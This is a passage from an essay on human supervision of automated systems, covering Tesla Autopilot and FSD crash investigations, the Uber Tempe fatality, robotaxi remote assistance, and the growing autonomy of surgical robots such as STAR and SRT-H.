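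This was a small group, but a field study of Tesla drivers on motorways also found a large effect. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reports that glances lasted only 0.3 seconds longer on average with Autopilot than in manual driving, but the share of glances longer than two seconds was 425 per cent higher. The long glances matter most because a car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 60 metres in two seconds.

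Drivers adjust their attention to conditions they can see. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites studies in which drivers using automation were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse. That adjustment doesn't help when the system makes a mistake on a clear, quiet road.

### The death in Tempe

Even people who supervise cars for a living can lose concentration. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), all seven safety drivers of an experimental vehicle showed normal attention on their first lap of a route, but only two did so on every later lap.

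On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings the following year in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It reconstructed the last few seconds:

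- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. It then waited for one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking.
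- At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded a warning and began to slow down. Vasquez took hold of the wheel just before the impact and braked after it.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, so that it would not interfere with Uber's own software.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But the board also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded operators. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing, and listed as a factor that Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk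 while impaired by drugs.

An operator in this position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over what the machine did. This protects the system and the company behind it.

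The criminal case fits this argument well. Uber chose the size of the crew, the delay and how closely to check on operators, but a prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB's report fits it less well, because the investigators spread the blame widely. Vasquez could also have braked if she had been watching. Elish's argument therefore explains the unequal consequences better than it excuses the operator.

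### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

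For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of these, it would have been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. These times are well above the average takeover time in experiments. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or began braking less than a second before the crash.

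These figures are good evidence that the drivers in those crashes were not supervising the car. They don't show how common such inattention was, because the sample leaves out journeys on which the driver noticed a hazard and avoided it.

In another 111 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car maintained its speed without steering to stay in its lane. This is a mode error, much like those Sarter and Woods found in airliners. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting the driver's steering and then switching off automatic steering. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed, so drivers could correct a small error without taking over completely.

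On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks on the driver's attention, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

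NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. The agency had already found 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes two further problems. When testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The second problem was with a setting meant to prevent the mode error, which made a turn of the wheel cancel cruise control as well as automatic steering. It was off by default on recalled cars, so owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could turn it off again while driving.

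The remedy might have lowered the crash rate despite the twenty crashes, so NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with and without the update.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA's later investigation of FSD concerns whether the car can detect when its cameras have become unreliable. Drivers need this information to know when to stop relying on the system, as in the invented fog example. FSD uses only cameras to sense the road, and Tesla added software meant to detect glare, fog or dust and warn the driver.

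In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. This is a more detailed stage of inquiry, not a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software warned about the cameras only immediately before the impact or not at all, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

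In July the agency asked Tesla for more information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that the system had reached its limits or that they were responsible for stepping in. If so, inattention alone would not explain the crashes, because a driver can watch the road carefully and still not know that the cameras can't see what the driver sees.

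A car can also put its driver in danger by stopping. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes from October 2025 in which a Tesla stood still in a motorway lane with driver assistance engaged and was hit from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Some level 2 systems stop the car if the driver doesn't respond, so the cars may have stopped because of a software error or because the driver was unresponsive. Tesla redacted its account of both crashes in the public reports, so outsiders can't tell which.

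### A verdict in Florida and a crash in Fairfield

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in the Florida Keys. A Tesla on Autopilot had run through a junction and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The Tesla's driver had dropped a phone and was reaching for it with a foot on the accelerator.

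The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Digital Trends reports that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The driver was plainly at fault in both the Florida and Tempe cases, but the Florida jury did not put all the blame on the driver. The Florida case was civil, so the jury could divide responsibility by percentage, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. Whether the operator becomes a moral crumple zone may therefore depend partly on whether the case is civil or criminal.

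Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators they had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active on impact, and the police had not released the car's model or software version. If the driver's account is right, neither the driving software nor the driver monitoring worked as it should have, but if FSD was off, the crash is little evidence about either.

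### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main defence is that its cars crash less often when they are driving themselves. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles without it. It gave the American average as one for every 702,000 miles.

The most obvious objection to comparing Autopilot's crash rate with that of manual driving is that people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and that a driving system makes no difference to either rate. If 95 per cent of the system's miles were on motorways but only 25 per cent of manual miles were, the system would have one crash every 1.74 million miles and manual drivers one every 615,000, so the system would look almost three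 times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

Another objection is that Tesla's count misses many crashes. NHTSA found that the company largely receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with everyone else's police-reported crashes could make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and newer cars tend to have better brakes and warning systems.

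Figures that make Tesla look bad need the same care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, about eight times the average American rate. But companies have to report minor collisions involving driverless cars, while ordinary drivers might never report similar ones.

Even a perfect comparison of supervised automation with manual driving would measure the driver and the system together. It could show that supervised automation is safer, but not how much of the difference is due to the driver's supervision. To work that out, researchers would need to know how often drivers stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

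### Cameras that watch the driver

Fitts and colleagues wanted machines to monitor people, but engineers mostly built machines that people have to monitor. In a modern level 2 car, the driver supervises the automation while the car checks that the driver is paying attention.

Older systems use a sensor to measure the slight force of a hand on the steering wheel, and warn the driver if they detect none for some time. This is a poor test of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting all of Autopilot's requirements. The sensor can also fail to detect a driver who is holding the wheel lightly and watching the road.

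Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so it works at night. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are closing. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or block the driver from using the system again.

Tesla's manual says that its camera monitoring does not work if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that owners have fooled it with doll heads and photographs of themselves, and that NBC News found 43 videos of owners sleeping or distracted while the car drove, including 17 from 2026. The videos show that drivers can get past the monitoring, but not how often they do. One owner who sleeps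 in the car told NBC that the taboo had faded as the system got better. Bainbridge would have recognised the problem, because a more reliable system gives its supervisor less reason to stay awake.

The evidence that monitoring changes what drivers do is stronger than the evidence that it makes them attentive. In a study published in 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave 14 people a Tesla each for a month. The cars, which checked for hands on the wheel, issued 3,858 attention warnings in more than 12,000 miles. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, so few of the warnings escalated. But a driver can learn to nudge the wheel without looking up from a phone for long. Cameras that watch the driver make this harder, though someone who is looking at the road may still be thinking about something else.

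Drivers must also be able to react in time, as well as pay attention. Tesla has advertised FSD with a 93-year-old owner who uses it to visit family. Lawyers who spoke to Osmonbekov objected that people with slow reactions or failing eyesight, who have the most to gain from a car that drives itself, may be the least able to supervise one.

### Remote assistants

A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to take over, so its makers provide help from a distance. SAE's standard distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which a person only gives the car information or advice. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, uses remote assistance. For example, if the car's software cannot reliably determine whether a lane is closed, it can send camera views and a question to an assistant, or request a suggested route. The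 assistant answers, but the software chooses and carries out the maneuver.

Remote assistance is close to Ferrell and Sheridan's supervisory control, except that the car's software determines when to involve a person. A remote assistant may not be watching a car until it sends a request for help, and then has to understand an unfamiliar street from a few pictures. The assistant usually has time to do this because the car can wait.

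One remote assistant can serve many cars if they seldom need help. If each car needs one minute of help every hour, 30 cars will keep an assistant busy half the time. But the requests may all come at once. When a power cut put traffic lights out across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing junctions. Waymo said the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

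Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a Waymo recall because the company's cars had kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). The review covers 2,895 vehicles. If the software wrongly determines that the car may pass a bus, nothing prompts the car to request help, and there is no driver to notice the mistake.

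In some cars, passengers could not intervene even in an emergency. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), and the agency is examining how Tesla certified that they meet federal safety standards.

### Level 3 and approval in Europe

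Level 3 has spread much more slowly than level 2. Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell a level 3 system in Germany, for use on motorways in limited conditions, but left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026 after weak demand. In July 2026 China published its first mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4, which takes effect in July 2027.

Manufacturers have a good reason to stay at level 2. A level 3 car must detect when it is reaching its limits and give the driver time to respond, and the manufacturer may be held responsible for what the car does in the meantime. At level 2, manufacturers can offer more functions on more roads while the driver remains responsible for all of them.

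European regulators are now deciding how far to allow this. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD as a supervised system after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. By September Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch approval without doing their own tests. Germany backed EU-wide approval in October, and Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" after the German transport ministry called its name misleading. A vote on EU-wide approval could come as early as December 2026. RDW has kept its safety assessment confidential at Tesla's request, so independent researchers can't check how it judged whether drivers would still be watching the road after months of use.

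## Surgeons, from remote hands to supervised robots, 1992 to 2026

Carmakers automated steering and then had to find ways to keep drivers attentive. Surgical robots developed in roughly the opposite order. The most widely used robot copies the surgeon's hand movements and does nothing by itself, and engineers have only recently trained robots of this type to carry out parts of an operation.

### Three early robots

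In November 1992 surgeons in Sacramento, California, used a robot called Robodoc to hollow out a patient's thigh bone for an artificial hip. Before the operation, the surgeon chose the implant and its position using a CT scan. In the operating theatre, the team fixed the bone to the robot and matched its position to the scan. The robot then milled the cavity while the surgeon watched, ready to stop it. This supervisory control suited bone because a clamped bone keeps the shape it had in the scan.

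*Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*, a historical review, credits Robodoc with hollowing the bone more effectively than human hands. But hollowing the bone is only one part of a hip replacement. In a randomised trial that Honl and colleagues published in 2003, system failures forced surgeons to finish 13 of 74 robotic operations by hand. Of the 61 hips the robot completed, 11 later dislocated, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Surgeons who operated again on the worst cases found torn hip tendons, so the dislocations may have been caused by how surgeons reached the bone rather than by the shape of the cavity.

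At Imperial College London, Brian Davies and colleagues built Acrobot, a robot with an arm that held a cutter for the surgeon to push. The cutter moved freely inside the region that the plan allowed, and motors stopped it at the edge. Unlike a haptic steering wheel, which a driver can overpower, Acrobot was designed to stop the surgeon from pushing the cutter across the boundary. In a 2006 trial of 28 partial knee replacements, Justin Cobb and colleagues found that every leg in the Acrobot group was within 2 degrees of the planned alignment, compared with 40 per cent in the conventional group. Mako, a current robot for hip and knee replacements, also keeps the surgeon's tool inside a boundary.

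The third design, the da Vinci, began as a way for surgeons to operate on wounded soldiers from a distance, according to *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*. Its makers turned to keyhole surgery when that became popular in ordinary hospitals. The surgeon sits at a console, sees a three-dimensional picture from inside the patient, and moves two sets of controls. Instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale, and a computer filters out hand tremor. The surgeon still makes every movement, so this is manual control through a remote link.

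The da Vinci became by far the most successful of the three. More than 60,000 surgeons have used it in more than 12 million operations, according to *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026). *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites manufacturer figures showing that about 3.15 million of those operations took place in 2025.

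One reason is that soft tissue stretches, slides and changes shape as the surgeon cuts it, so a plan based on a scan soon goes out of date. A robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements needs no such plan, because the surgeon adjusts continuously. The same machine can also work on a prostate, a womb or a bowel, whereas Robodoc was designed for bone. The da Vinci's success therefore doesn't show that surgeons prefer less automation for a given job. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) points out that the hardware could already move by itself, but regulators had not approved this.

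### Six levels of autonomy

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for medical robots that resembles the one for cars. The table follows the version in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), which gives the da Vinci as an example of level 0. Mako and AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue, are listed at the levels whose definitions they seem to fit.

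| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies movements | Makes every movement | da Vinci |
| 1 | Guides or limits movements | Keeps continuous control | Mako |
| 2 | Carries out one task | Sets up and starts the task | AquaBeam |
| 3 | Proposes plans and carries one out | Selects or approves the plan | STAR (experimental) |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions and acts on them | Supervises | None in routine use |
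| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None |

Autonomy levels mean different things for surgical robots and cars. A surgeon using a level 3 robot watches it work, while the driver of a level 3 car may read a book until the car signals the driver to take over. In that respect, level 3 surgery is closer to level 2 driving.

Most robots in hospitals are near the bottom of the scale. Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) classified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86 per cent at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts most commercial systems at level 0. The classifications differ because Lee and colleagues' scale starts at level 1, so they had to count remote-controlled robots there.

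Either is harder to reconcile with the claim by Jacobs, a trauma surgeon, that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4. He may have had in mind a 2025 experiment on gallbladders from dead pigs, which he mentions elsewhere in the article, but no surgeon can buy such a robot. Another review, *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, found no examples of level 4. The sources disagree partly because the original definitions of the levels are loose. Saeidi and colleagues complain that the definitions lack concrete measures for telling one level from the next, and a robot's level can depend on whether the task is taken to be a stitch, a row of stitches or an operation.

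### The surgeon leaves the table

Even at level 0, the da Vinci changed how the surgical team works by moving the surgeon away from the patient to a console. Until the 1980s, usually only the surgeon and the closest assistant could see into the wound. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article led from King's College London, describes how keyhole cameras then showed everyone the surgeon's view on a screen, which let nurses and assistants do more of the work. The da Vinci kept this shared view.

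A good scrub nurse learns to anticipate a particular surgeon, often from unspoken cues. A surgeon operating a robot sits across the room with their face in a viewer, so they give fewer of these cues and can't see the nurse's. In the terms Klein and colleagues used for human teams, the people in the room have to work harder to maintain common ground, even though the robot makes no decisions. The people at the table also have new jobs, such as attaching the robot's arms and changing its instruments, and the anaesthetist has to reach the patient around the arms.

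In early 2026 a surgeon in London remotely removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. Jacobs asks how such a team would manage a serious complication, since the surgeon can't walk over to the table.

Trainees lost the most from the move to robotic surgery. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and published the results in 2019. In open surgery, the surgeon needs help from a trainee, who starts by holding tissue out of the way, then closes wounds, and gradually takes over harder parts while the surgeon stands opposite. At a da Vinci console, one person controls all the instruments, so the surgeon no longer needs that help. Handing over the controls also makes the operation slower and riskier. As a result, many trainees spent most of the time watching.

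Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than their general training allowed, rehearsed at length with simulators and videos, and took on operations near the limit of their ability with little supervision. He called this "shadow learning". It helped those trainees but left the others further behind, and it presumably exposed patients to more risk than the hospitals intended.

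The trainees lost practice because the expert could now work alone, not because the robot had automated any of the surgeon's work. This differs from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but automation could add that problem too. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who follows continuous prompts from a computer may complete an operation without learning the anatomy or what to do when something fails. It proposes testing whether the trainee can still perform after the guidance stops.

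### STAR and the pig intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) can sew together two cut ends of small intestine. This is hard for a robot because the tissue is soft and moves with each breath, and a gap between stitches can let the contents leak into the abdomen. An earlier version had done it in open surgery, with the intestine held still outside the body. In 2022 Saeidi and colleagues reported that STAR had done it through small openings in an animal, with the intestine inside the body.

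One robotic arm carries a motorised sewing tool and another carries the cameras. The work goes as follows:

1. People place fluorescent markers at the corners of the tissue, which an infrared camera can see through a little blood.
2. A neural network follows the markers and detects the pause between breaths, when the tissue is still.
3. The computer measures the tissue's shape and generates two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discards any plan in which the tool would hit the tissue.
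4. The operator selects a plan.
5. The robot places a stitch, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
6. The computer measures the tissue again. If it has moved more than 3 millimetres, the operator gets a prompt to make a new plan.

If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position on a screen and repeats the stitch. Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel, which the researchers moved to imitate breathing.

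| Artificial bowel | STAR | Surgeon, hand-held tools | Surgeon, da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing, relative to the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 min | 51 min | 32 min |

STAR was the most consistent, and the surgeons using the da Vinci were by far the fastest. Replanning and supervision took up about 20 minutes of STAR's time.

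The researchers then used STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth with hand-held tools for comparison. They added human checks for safety, including approval each time before the robot fired the needle. STAR placed 57 of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, and the operator had to adjust the other 29. The surgeon placed 12 of 21 correctly at the first attempt. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26.

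A week later, the researchers removed the joined sections and pumped them up until they leaked or the pressure reached 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join held to that limit, as did two of STAR's four, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons in preventing leaks. One comparison animal is too few to show this, and STAR's two weak joins are a reason for caution.

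The operator was also much busier than the word "autonomous" implies. The robot placed 86 stitches in about four hours of operating, so the operator had to approve a needle at least every three minutes on average, and a third of the stitches needed correcting. This was very different from the boring supervisory work Bainbridge described. If a later version needed only one correction in a thousand stitches, the supervisor would be in much the same position as a driver using a good level 2 system.

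### SRT-H and the gallbladder

STAR's designers specified the order of its steps in advance. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a research version of the da Vinci robot to imitate people. The task was the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes two small tubes with clips and cuts them.

The system has two learned programs, called policies. The high-level policy takes in camera images and produces an instruction for the current task, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The low-level policy uses the selected instruction or correction, along with the images, to move the robot's arms.

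A video on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the system correcting an error. The clip applier closes in on both tubes at once. The high-level policy switches to a correction, the low-level policy moves the tool to take in only one tube, and the task continues. Because the two policies communicate in ordinary language, a person could give corrections the same way. The surgeon would then be able to direct the robot without taking over the controls, as Woods and Sarter had wanted for airliners.

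The robot learned to recover from errors by training on human demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded them, performing the task normally in some and deliberately starting with an instrument in the wrong place in others to show how to correct it.

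The work consists of 17 tasks. In nine of them, the robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube and cuts it, then clips and cuts the second tube the same way. In the other eight, it returns to a starting position after each clip or cut so that people can load a new clip or change the instrument.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen in training, and it completed all 17 tasks on every one without a person correcting it. This is a considerable achievement, because the chance of failure grows with each task in the sequence. If each task had a 99 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 84 per cent of the time. For the whole sequence to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each task could fail only about once in 1,700 attempts.

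Eight successes can't establish that kind of reliability. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing eight in a row. The test also left out much of what makes the operation difficult:

- The gallbladders were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The researchers did use red dye to imitate the look of blood, and the robot coped, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut artery.
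- In the procedure that Hansen and colleagues describe, people first dissect the tissue to expose the two tubes. Surgeons can mistake one structure for another at this stage, and cutting the wrong duct is among the most serious errors in the operation.
- They excluded about 10 per cent of the specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A surgeon can't exclude a patient for this.

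### Live animals in 2026

Robots have since used learned policies to operate on live animals, though with more help. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported removing the appendix from rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and trained a policy to control two robotic arms. They then tried the policy on four other rabbits, using electrosurgery, which cuts tissue by passing an electric current through it.

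The robot completed the task in three of the four rabbits, with the policy in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The surgeon placed the instruments before each attempt and could take over at any moment. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The policy also relied on the surgeon to press a key indicating the phase of the operation: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. Yee and colleagues had built a program to identify the phase from the video, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 per cent of the time. In earlier simulations, when the policy was given the correct phase, it got as far as closing its jaws on the tissue at the correct place, without pressing dangerously on the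 entry point, in 81 per cent of runs. When a program trained on video of the demonstrations estimated the phase instead, the figure was 25 per cent.

Engineers often judge a policy by how closely its movements match recorded ones. In the simulations, this score improved as Yee and colleagues retrained more of the vision network, but the share of runs with dangerous pressure on the entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. The score alone could therefore mislead anyone who has to approve such a system.

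Another experiment that month automated the job of the assistant who holds the camera during keyhole surgery, while the surgeon still operated. An earlier robot called AESOP, which the FDA approved in 1994, moved the camera on spoken command. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, built a camera robot that needs no commands. It identifies the stage of the operation and what the instruments are doing, estimates where the surgeon is likely to look, and moves the camera accordingly. It did this throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs, and the researchers measured a steadier and better view than a human assistant provided.

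Gao and colleagues based the camera's decisions on explicit rules about the scene, so that people can trace each movement to a reason. They argue that a surgeon who can't anticipate the camera will hesitate. This is close to what Klein and colleagues meant by mutual predictability. A camera that follows the surgeon's attention for a whole operation is also more like a teammate than a robot that sews one seam. But holding the camera is often a trainee's job, so automating it could take more practice away from trainees, who Beane found were already missing out on it.

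None of these experiments involved patients. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a May 2026 review which found that the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery had been done only on animals and on tissue outside the body. Surgeons already use narrower automated procedures on patients, such as AquaBeam's removal of prostate tissue within a boundary the surgeon sets.

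### Approving a machine's suggestions

Every system that proposes a plan or marks a structure on a screen depends on the surgeon to reject bad suggestions. A test of how well surgeons do this must measure how often they accept correct suggestions and how often they accept incorrect ones.

The gap between the two figures matters more than either figure alone, because a wider gap makes a surgeon's approval better evidence that the suggestion was right. A surgeon who accepted everything would approve 100 per cent of both right and wrong suggestions, and one who tossed a coin would approve 50 per cent of both. In either case, the approval would give no information about whether a suggestion was right.

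In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right, and surgeons accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. They would accept 72 right suggestions and 6 wrong ones, so about 8 per cent of the accepted suggestions would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent if nobody had checked them. Although a surgeon would have formally approved every action, this oversight would add only a little safety, and surgeons would reject 18 good suggestions to catch 4 bad ones.

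Even a poor result on such a test would not establish automation bias, because a surgeon might have misread the anatomy and picked out the same wrong structure without the suggestions. A test on still images would also rule out many of the checks surgeons can make in an operation, such as pulling the tissue aside, changing the camera's angle, looking for the pulse of an artery or asking a colleague. Surgeons might catch more errors in an operation than in the test, but they would also be working under time pressure, perhaps after months in which the system had nearly always been right.

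Videos are closer to a real operation, though the surgeon still can't touch anything. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study, surgeons watched videos of operations and recorded any injuries they noticed. In one analysis, surgeons with a Japanese certificate of skill in keyhole surgery recognised the injury 70.4 per cent of the time with an AI overlay and 84.6 per cent without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it's possible that overlays sometimes distract experts.

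For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents. Of these, 79.2 per cent had never used AI tools while operating, but 75.5 per cent were confident about relying on clinically validated tools. They most wanted help with recognising anatomy and detecting risks, and were less interested in advice on decisions. That preference is sensible because a surgeon can check a highlighted artery against the tissue more easily than a recommendation about what to do next.

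### Who is in charge

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* forecasts that surgeons will move from handling instruments to supervising robots. They would choose how much autonomy to allow the robot for each task, watch it work and step in when necessary. Scrub nurses would supervise robots that pass instruments, other nurses would coordinate robots that fetch supplies, and data scientists and engineers would join the team. The forecast comes from people who work in the field and is mostly without dates, and there is still little evidence from live animals.

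The article proposes that AI generate options for the next step, each with an estimated chance of success. The surgeon would select one, change it if necessary and carry it out, and the rest of the team would then receive instructions. The aim is to keep one person clearly in charge. If everyone in the room could see the computer's recommendations, a nurse or an assistant might reasonably ask why the surgeon was doing something else.

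That question could save a patient. The same article notes that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker have sometimes ignored colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results, and it expresses the hope that AI will give other team members the evidence to speak up. Yet its proposal would restrict operational information to the core decision-makers. A hospital could reduce this conflict by showing the warnings to everyone and leaving the final choice to the surgeon, much as any team member can now call for a pause.

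People working with AI also tend to do badly at tasks like choosing from a computer's options. The article itself cites research showing that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the poorest results in decision-making. The proposal may therefore do more to settle who is responsible for a decision than to improve it.

Two commentaries published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* discuss what a supervisor would need. Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi, of the American hospital group Northwell Health, think AI could make surgery more uniform and improve its results, but want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgement to oversee an autonomous system. Beane's trainees show why developing that judgement needs deliberate planning. The routine steps a robot is likely to take over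 first are also the ones beginners practise on.

Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University, who helped to develop Robodoc at IBM, would rely more on the machine. He wants people and robots to share an awareness of the situation, surgeons to communicate their intentions clearly, and models of each patient's anatomy to keep the robot inside protective boundaries. Such boundaries would extend Acrobot's principle to soft tissue, where they have to move with the organ. Their advantage is that they don't depend on the surgeon to notice every mistake in time.

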